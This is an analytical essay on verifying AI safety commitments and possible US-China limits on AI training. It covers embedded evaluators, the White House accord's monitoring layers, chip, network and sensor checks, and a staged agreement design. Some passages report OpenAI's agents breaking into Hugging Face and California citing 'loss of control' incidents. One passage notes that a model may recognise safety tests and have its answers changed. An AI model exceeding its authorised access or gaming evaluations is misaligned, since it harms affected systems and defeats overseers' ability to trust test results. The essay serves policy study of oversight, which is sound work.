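Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the pilots, but its most important criticism for verification is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators will study what the company's models do, within limits the company has set. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq were similarly limited when they examined only what the government had declared. Apollo did win one useful protection, the right to explain publicly what it could not assess and why.

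OpenAI had also fired three employees in the weeks before it signed the agreements, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator where to look. The Soviet and Syrian cases suggest that inspectors need this kind of help most.

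Even generous access can leave evaluators with more material than they can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at the company, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered far less reliable than people. Several specialists also told NPR that tests poorly predict how models will behave outside the settings where they were tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

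### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other computer systems, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

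Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord gives outsiders a formal role in checking compliance. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing. An auditor may confirm that a company's controls work as intended even though the company designed them to be easy to meet.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then too. These promises are better than a general one to empower safety teams, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. All the dates are still ahead, so nobody can yet say whether the companies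 will meet them. OpenAI already counts its November pilots towards the accord.

### What the promises produced

The promises led to many documents, some of them useful. Twelve companies wrote down which risks they would not accept, so researchers could criticise the thresholds and point out who had published nothing. OpenAI's critics could quote Altman's own words about employee-like access when criticising him. GovAI says that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements. Chayes and Chayes described the same move from loose to firmer rules in the ozone treaties, though a law that relies on vague frameworks may be vague too.

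The laws mainly took over the duties to publish and report, not a duty to stop. The most demanding promise in any of these documents was Anthropic's pause, which the company withdrew when competition made it harder to keep. The commitment to secure model weights had the least public evidence behind it, though a failure there could let a hostile government obtain a model.

A voluntary promise can also take the place of a stricter rule. NPR reported that the accord signalled no government regulation for now, and Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". It is hard to say how much the accord contributed to the absence of regulation, since Trump was unwilling to impede the industry's growth anyway.

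State governments can take AI companies to court. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A prosecutor can demand documents that no evaluator has seen, and a judge can impose penalties that the accord does not include. No court has these powers over China and the United States if one breaks a promise to the other.

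## A limit on AI training: what could be checked today

If the United States and China agreed on rules for AI training, how well each could check the other's compliance would depend on what they had promised. Daley sets out a demanding example in which each country would declare in advance every training run that used more than an agreed amount of computing power. Any undeclared run above that amount would be a breach. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that would show any tampering. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask for access to a site when the two did not match.

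This agreement would give warning of stronger models but would not prevent them. Daley thinks it could suit both countries if neither expected a small lead to last, and if an emergency effort to catch up would be worse than giving up secrecy. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would not want to warn its rival, however good the checks were.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divides the checking into four tasks. Its lead author also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared run happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that the country had no hidden data centres. A cheater would pick whichever task had the weakest checks. If the checks caught 95, 95, 90 and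 30 percent of cheating on the four tasks, the agreement would have only about a 30 percent chance of catching a careful cheater. In the earlier examples, a 30 percent chance was enough to deter a government with little to gain, but not one that saw a decisive prize.

### How large a forbidden run would be

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that specialists use as a unit of measurement, can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so suppose that each one sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 40 percent of the maximum. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Suppose also that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A 90-day run would then need the following:

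| Operations in the run | Chips | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A government could hardly hide the largest of these. It would need the output of a medium-sized power station, and satellites could photograph its construction long before training began. The smallest would fit in part of an ordinary office building and use about as much electricity as a big supermarket.

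It is less clear at what point between these two sizes a data centre becomes too small to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s. But that figure comes from a single analysis, which does not show how much smaller a detectable facility could be, and there is little research on facilities whose owners try to hide them.

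Ten thousand chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a government that was cheating would need a much larger facility to do 10²⁶ in that time. But over a full year, it would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. The longer run would delay its model by nine months and give the other side more time to find the site.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and might confuse them with other industrial buildings. They think searching for secret sites might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. For smaller sites, they would rather track the chips from the factory onwards.

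### Checks in and around the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three rely on hardware and three on people.

One hardware check would use security features inside the AI chips. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, recording the code and data that produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Versions of both features already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit.

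The partners in that pilot were cooperating. Under an agreement between rivals, the suspect would own the chips, guard the building and perhaps have made the chips itself. Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features would withstand such an opponent. They cite a graduate student who broke the security of an Intel component using a laptop, and 55 vulnerabilities that, by Intel's count, came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If manufacturers could make the chips secure, though, this layer would leave the smallest margin of error, because it would record the computation directly.

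Another layer would use network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. They could fit taps to chips already in use, and both governments could examine the design beforehand. But the most informative links, between individual chips, often use proprietary parts or sit in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign those links. Taps farther away would capture less data. The taps are useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key, which may weaken the owner's security.

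Each side would also worry that the other had hidden something in the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to collect evidence without a chip that both sides trust. In a scheme of this kind, a piece of glass with no electronics splits the light in a fibre-optic cable, so each side gets a copy of the signal on its own computer. The inspectors' computer turns the data into short codes, called hashes, which change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal what it contains. Only the hashes leave the building. Later the inspectors pick some at random, and the owner has to reproduce the original data in a sealed room. This method is easier to apply to a model's answers to customers than to training, in which thousands of chips may work on a single step.

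Random checks can be effective if each one is reliable. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses some of them for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. The run would use about a third of the centre's chip time, so ten checks on randomly chosen slices of that time would miss it only about 2 percent of the time. A run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 0.3 percent, and inspectors would need about 930 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it, which an automated system could manage. The unsolved problem is making sure that a slice of secret work cannot pass as declared work.

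The last hardware layer would use sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside the chips. Inspectors would estimate how much work the chips had done and subtract the declared work. To test the declarations, they would repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run on computers at a secure site. The inspectors would supply and guard those computers, while the inspected country would control what information left the site. Researchers still need better ways to catch results faked to pass this test. Precise measurements might also require millions of sensors, one for every chip.

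Fewer sensors would mean larger errors. If inspectors could account for a data centre's work only to within 5 percent, a centre with 100,000 chips could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000. In 90 days these would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well short of 10²⁶ but sixteen times 10²⁴. Twenty such centres pooling their hidden capacity could exceed 10²⁶.

Baker and colleagues concluded that, without substantial research progress, a determined state could probably get around all three hardware layers. In early 2025, they found that little or no work was being done on most of the problems they listed. They mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one group of hardware checks, about a tenth of what the United States spent directly on INF inspections in a year.

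### Employees, interviews and spies

The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. One is a formal whistleblower programme. Employees could confidentially see some of their employer's declarations and would regularly meet inspectors in person, so that their government could not easily silence them. The programme could also offer anonymity and financial rewards. Many people could report a breach. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres.

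A large workforce does not guarantee that anyone will speak out, however. Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people, and its first important defector left more than fourteen years after the germ-weapons ban took effect. A government could also give a secret training run to a small, carefully vetted team. This may become easier as AI models do more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to know.

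In another layer, inspectors would interview employees and compare their answers. This would catch people who had not agreed on a story or who lied badly. Inspectors could limit the questions to agreed subjects to protect other secrets. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much stronger, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

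The remaining layer is national intelligence, including spies, intercepted messages and hacking. It is the only one that can work without the suspect's cooperation. Smaller countries could often rely on the American and Chinese services, since the United States and China would each have their own reasons to look for cheating by the other. But a government that learned of a breach from a spy might not be able to show others the evidence without exposing its source.

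Suppose each of these three layers had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66 percent. They would not be fully independent, because a small and loyal team would be harder to expose by any of these means, so the true figure would lie between 30 and 66 percent. Even 66 percent would fall short of the 75 percent needed to deter a government that saw a decisive prize.

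### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could make up for much of the missing technology by letting inspectors into data centres. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against a register of serial numbers, install cameras, and monitor whatever went in or out. These measures need no new technology, whereas in 2024 they estimated that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away.

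An inspected country could leave some chips off the register, so inspectors would also want the manufacturers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to trace because nobody had tracked them centrally. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 95 percent of them, the other 50,000 could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 95 percent of the chips to verify even a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

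Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out how they are being used. One of Scher and Thiergart's most practical ideas is to divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips. Chips would communicate quickly within a group but only slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to customers, but not to exchange the constant updates that groups would need to train one large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code.

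A group of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to do 10²⁶ operations, but more than seven months to do 10²⁴. The method would therefore be much better at enforcing the higher limit. It would also hinder lawful work that needs faster connections, such as generating video. It might fail if researchers found ways to train across slow connections.

### A much lower limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, has published a draft agreement with much stricter limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on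 models that already existed. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ mark by mid-2025. (The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴.)

The draft sets its limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A limit that inspectors can enforce by watching large data centres may therefore be useful for only a few years unless the parties lower it.

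To enforce such a low limit, the draft would require governments to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so smaller clusters could remain unmonitored. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Because a 60-day training run could start and finish between updates, the draft would also give inspectors continuing access to the chips.

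American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing, after seeing the training code and data. They could not take storage devices out of the building, but they could remember what they read. Either country could also block the other's research by withholding approval.

A government with a million chips would have to hide about 32,000 of them, or 3.2 percent, for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 320, or 0.03 percent, for a run of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips, and they warn that most of the layers might not work for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict whether their measures would prevent secret state projects. Because chip records are so incomplete, their limit looks much harder to enforce than to justify.

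### What a limit on training would miss

Even with a perfect register, a government or company could split a training run among several sites, companies or countries so that no site passed the threshold. The parties would need a way to identify the pieces as parts of one run and a rule for adding them up. They would also need cooperation from the other countries where Chinese and American companies rent computing power. If inspectors found a breach in a rented data centre, they would have to decide whether to blame the landlord, the customer or the customer's government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would count against them.

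More efficient training methods are harder to police. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on them, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, grouped by whether they concern secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips or the wider spread of the technology. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. Some research needs large experiments, which would show up in the use of chips, but a researcher can also have a useful idea at home. Checking the restrictions would probably rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

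Models can also improve after their main training. Developers can train them further on particular tasks, or let them do more computation before answering, which Daley notes can add abilities without a new training run. The draft would limit further training to 10²³ operations, which 32 chips could do in 90 days, so inspectors would struggle to detect a breach. Scher and colleagues leave most use of existing models unrestricted, and say that controlling it would require more invasive measures.

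Daley also points out that a system that finds a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants records made during training and a quick procedure for challenging them. Baker and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is unclear, inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, and, as a more disruptive step, demand that a cluster stop work temporarily. An honest government would lose valuable computing time if a false alarm shut down its data centre, so it would want strict rules about when inspectors could demand a shutdown.

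### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. Inspections always risk exposing other secrets, and AI increases that risk because the software that detects cheating can also infer other things from the same data. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival that combined these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchases might work out how quickly the country could expand its AI for a war. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better software.

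Suppose, with invented numbers, that hourly power records let inspectors catch 40 percent of cheating, and the inspected government tolerates the other information they reveal. Better software lets inspectors catch 60 percent but also exposes the schedule of a secret military project. The government then agrees to provide only monthly totals, which let inspectors catch 25 percent even with the better software. Critics in the other country call this inadequate and demand more access, which makes the inspected government even more suspicious. Daley calls this a feedback loop and thinks domestic opponents of an agreement could exploit it by treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

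Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so a government might prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without showing the model or the data. The secure computers that Baker and colleagues propose serve the same purpose by testing a model in isolation and releasing little more than a pass or fail. One pass-or-fail result a day would release 365 bits in a year, while a large model takes up trillions, so nobody could steal the model this way.

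These methods answer Daley best when the secret is inside the model. They help less with the date, size and location of a run, because the agreement may require a government to declare them. Even a flawless proof about a declared run gives no evidence about a hidden cluster, and the inspectors would have to trust the computer that produced the proof. Daley reports that recent research has measured and reduced the information that leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole system of checks would hold up against a state. Safeguards on inspections can't control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

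He therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. American and Chinese specialists could begin testing this in parallel national exercises before their governments settle on negotiating positions. His argument applies most strongly to continuous records of power and network traffic, which reveal much besides compliance, and least to pass-or-fail tests. Better monitoring would leave less room for agreement mainly if inspectors' ability to draw inferences improved faster than their means of limiting what they saw.

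### Which other AI promises could be checked

A duty to declare very large training runs is probably the easiest AI promise to check, because such runs need large buildings, scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear checks also relied on physical measurements. For example, inspectors under the INF treaty could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, and independent experts could confirm the results. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying the inner workings of models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

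Safety testing could also be checked, provided the agreement names the tests. Inspectors could run them in a protected environment and confirm that the tested model had the same code and weights as the one in use. Testing only the public version would not be enough, because a dishonest developer might recognise the test and change the answers, and its secret models would not be available to the public. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing is still young, so a dangerous model might pass every agreed test. It is therefore much easier to verify that a developer ran a particular test than that its model is safe.

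A duty to report incidents is harder to check. A government may be able to trace an intrusion into its own networks, but it would be unlikely to discover a failure that stayed inside the other country's laboratories unless an employee reported it. It could therefore partly verify compliance with a rule on cross-border intrusions, but a rule on near misses would depend almost entirely on the other side's honesty.

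Human control of weapons is the hardest of these promises to verify. As Baker and colleagues note, narrow military uses may need only small AI systems, so checks on large data centres would often miss them. An army could show foreign inspectors that an operator must approve each shot, then change the software the next day. It could record every approval, but it is unlikely to share those records with an enemy during a war. Even genuine records might show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had time to consider the decision.

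## Starting with weak checks and adding stronger ones: proposals for AI

Two governments could begin reporting AI incidents to each other within weeks, but most of the tools for checking a limit on training still need years of research. Several people therefore propose that governments start with promises they can already check, at least in part, and add limits as monitoring improves. Nuclear inspections also grew stronger in steps after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, though nobody had planned those steps.

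### Asking for the tools first

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The first signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that people would lose control of the result. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

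The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if they all cooperated.

They also left open what the tools would be. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) suggested that a US government testing body and the AI companies form a consortium to build test sites, run prize competitions, and construct one data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. IFP favoured measures that would be worth having even if AI never automates its own research.

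In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Embedded evaluators would come first because they would make later promises verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. He added that the steps need not come strictly in order. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described the third step as cooperating with China on AI safety while keeping export controls, and welcomed the new incident channel.

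Both governments rejected the September essay. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokesman complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, or he might oppose a pause whatever China did.

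Amodei was asking China to help slow AI development while urging Washington to deny it advanced chips, so Beijing had some reason to think it would be the one held back. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the safety talks. They would not offer China better chips in return for safety promises or use the talks to hold back Chinese models.

### What would come first

Most proposals begin with ways for governments to warn each other. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress recommended an "AI red phone" as the first of five results to aim for, and the American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a channel of that kind. The center also suggested that American officials open the dialogue with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and let the Chinese ask questions.

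Its second recommendation was that the two sides agree on a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, as distinct from ordinary commercial competition. They could start with a narrow definition and widen it later. The quoted phrase came from a Chinese state television post that observers widely took as Beijing's conditions for the talks. Another condition in the post was that the United States first show that its rules apply to its own companies. The center thinks the United States has mostly met this condition, since state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from 2028.

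The center also wants a working group with a fixed date for its next meeting, a joint statement by the two presidents, and a promise to publish research on keeping AI under human control. The promise to publish would be useful even if China broke it, because Chinese developers could use the American research to make their own models safer, which would protect Americans too.

Exchanges on testing would come next. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit them at first to a few risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. They would discuss red lines or limits on releasing models only after the talks had restored a minimum of trust. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay, goes further. Once a warning channel exists, engineers would agree on how to measure dangerous abilities, through an international standards committee on which both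 countries already sit. Developers would then test each model before release against three rules: it must not improve itself without human approval, help with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The essay cites the precedent of commercial aviation, where technicians agreed on how to take measurements before governments decided what to do about the results.

Daley recommends joint technical trials of monitoring, like those seismologists held before the nuclear test ban, before governments settle their positions on a treaty. The two sides would agree in advance which methods of cheating to test for. They would disclose who paid for each study, have others repeat it, and report the margin of error. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close, though it would not settle how much risk to accept.

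Declarations and inspections would follow the trials, and some proposals end with a strict limit. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations as the last stage. MacCarthy and Schonander would be satisfied with talks that never produced even a shared norm. People who agree on the first step may therefore disagree about where it should lead.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with American companies. It argues that the US government could make them slow down with almost no preparation, and that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

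### A three-stage design

Suppose the United States and China combined these ideas in three stages, improving the checks each time before raising the reward for cheating.

In the first stage, each government promises to report within 72 hours any AI agent from its territory that enters the other's government systems without permission. It also promises to exchange testing methods twice a year and to count the advanced AI chips in its own country. The other side can check the reports against the intrusions that its own technicians trace. A government that hides an incident avoids some embarrassment but gains little else. If getting caught would hurt it ten times as much as successfully hiding the incident would help it, a detection chance of about 9 percent is enough to deter it. Nobody checks the chip counts yet, and each government keeps its own figures. But counting now preserves figures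 that would be hard to reconstruct after owners had moved or resold the chips.

The parties move to the next stage after two surprise drills in which each side's duty officer reaches the other's within a day and both sides give an invented incident the same severity rating. The drills let the parties test the channel and the shared definitions without waiting for a real accident.

In the second stage, each government opens two commercial data centres for a six-month trial of monitoring equipment. Neither government accepts a limit on training. The host's engineers run hidden computing jobs, and visiting inspectors try to find them. A cheater could use the trial to learn how the other side's detectors work. It could also keep its best methods of concealment out of the trial, making the equipment look better than it was. Neither side could rule this out, so each would need its own engineers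 to attack the equipment at home.

The number of hidden jobs the inspectors must find depends on how tempted the parties will be to cheat later. In the earlier example, deterring a government that saw a decisive prize required a 75 percent chance of detection. If inspectors found 19 of 20 hidden jobs, the parties could be 95 percent confident that inspectors would find at least 78 percent of jobs hidden in the same ways. If they found 18, that figure would be about 72 percent, which is too low. The parties therefore move on only if the inspectors find at least 19 of 20 and the chip counts from the first stage roughly match the manufacturers' sales records. The chip counts are needed because a trial inside a declared data centre does not test for secret ones.

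In the third stage, both governments declare large training runs in advance, admit inspectors, and accept a limit on the runs' size. A government could now gain a lot by cheating. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations and each country has a million chips. At the rate assumed earlier, a hidden group of about 79,000 chips could reach the limit in a year. Inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of the chips to be sure that no such group existed. At a yearly review, the parties could lower the limit, but only to a level that they could verify with the chip records.

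### Devices that make the stages safer

When an agreement has an expiry date, governments have to decide again whether they want it. An agreement without one continues as it is when talks stall, as the germ-weapons ban has since 1975. If the first-stage promises lapsed after two years, a government that wanted stronger checks could refuse to renew them unchanged. But the warning channel should not expire, because its renewal might come due during a dispute, when both sides needed it most.

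Scheduled reviews make it easier to change a rule without accusing anyone. If one government suddenly asked for a lower training limit, the other might suspect that the first had caught someone cheating or had fallen behind. An annual review would let both raise such changes as routine. Daley also recommends short cycles of testing that the parties can revise.

The agreement also needs triggers, events that start the next stage or bring a limit into force. IFP suggests deciding now which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If companies crossed the threshold, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power from that research to safety work or ordinary products. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold can accept such a rule because they expect it never to apply. But measuring whether a company has reached the threshold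 requires data that is mostly inside the company. A government that wanted to delay the trigger could let its companies report less.

The right to withdraw makes it easier to join, since a party that discovers cheating can openly stop complying. The notice period should be longer than a training run. If a government could leave with 30 days' notice and then train a forbidden model in 90, the others would have four months to respond. With six months' notice, they would have nine. A government that expected a decisive advantage might ignore the notice period. Daley suggests graduated responses, such as closer inspections or suspending access to markets, so that a party that suspects cheating has options besides doing nothing or leaving.

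Limits that take effect only once the checks work protect an honest party from restraining itself while its rival cheats unseen. But they also give a veto to any government that dislikes the limit, because it can make the trials fail by refusing to let inspectors attach their equipment. A deadline would help by ending the second stage if the trials had not succeeded within, say, 18 months. It would not force a reluctant government to accept a limit, but each side would know who had refused what without having given up any training.

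### Whether to start now

Supporters of an early start hope that officials will get into the habit of cooperating. That would help them reach the right person quickly, but they would learn little about whether the other side would keep a harder promise. A government that planned to cheat on training would have good reason to report small incidents faithfully. Suppose an honest government reports 90 percent of incidents and a future cheater 85 percent. If five incidents occur and all are reported, the other side should raise its estimate that the government is honest only from 50 to about 57 percent. The Center for American Progress replies that talks do not require trust, as long as both sides understand how bad losing control of AI would be. This is a good reason to start talking, but the first stage still can't replace the trials in the second.

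Negotiating shared terms takes time, which is another reason to begin early. The center acknowledges that people in China define "loss of control" in many ways, and that a government can always find a reason to reject a definition. Engineers could start with what they can measure, such as whether an agent entered a computer system without permission, and leave the broader terms for later.

An accident might suddenly make governments want an agreement, and they would then have to rely on the channels, staff and equipment they already had. The nuclear agency could respond to the Iraqi scandal because it already had inspectors and laboratories. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to change its approach to releasing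 models that anyone can download. But she thinks China would probably close itself off and not share what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. An existing duty to report might not prevent this, but it would make the silence a breach of the agreement. mtslive's *America First* is skeptical that global cooperation will work, but still supports building the tools before anyone needs them, partly because rushed rules could concentrate the market in a few companies.

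The opportunity may also shrink. The China Focus essay counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the forefront of AI in the two countries, few enough for their governments to summon the chief executives by name. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will get harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. But haste can also leave terms vague. In Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed on human control of military decisions without defining which decisions.

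Opponents of an early start fear that a weak first agreement will become the most that governments ever accept. The germ-weapons ban is evidence for this, since its members are still arguing over whether to discuss inspections, but the ozone treaties became much stricter within five years. It is harder for governments to stop at the first stage if the agreement names the next stage, sets a date for deciding on it and then expires, though they can always renew a weak text. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of best practices would be more likely to stall there, because they do not intend it to lead to a limit.

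Another objection is that the weaker party will use the talks to gain time. Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the first two stages, the talks would gain the weaker party little time, because neither side stops training. The United States would lose something only if it also made concessions to keep the talks going, such as loosening its chip controls.

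The objection is stronger in the third stage, where who gains depends on the kind of limit. Under a fixed ceiling, the side that is behind can keep improving until it reaches the ceiling, and the leader loses its advantage. If both sides agreed to develop AI at half their normal speed, a lead of six months would take a year to close. Amodei thinks the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. That may be true of a speed limit, but China would then have good reason to refuse it. The two governments would have to bargain over this directly, and better monitoring would not settle it.

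The hardest objection to answer is that AI advances faster than governments can negotiate. The protocol for inspecting germ-weapons facilities took six years to draft and then failed. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate used earlier, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two to keep out equally capable models. The agreement could lower the limit automatically unless both parties objected. But inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of a country's million chips after one year and 99 percent after two, compared with 92 percent at the start. If the counting fell behind, the governments would have to choose between a limit they could not enforce and one that allowed the models they had meant to prevent.
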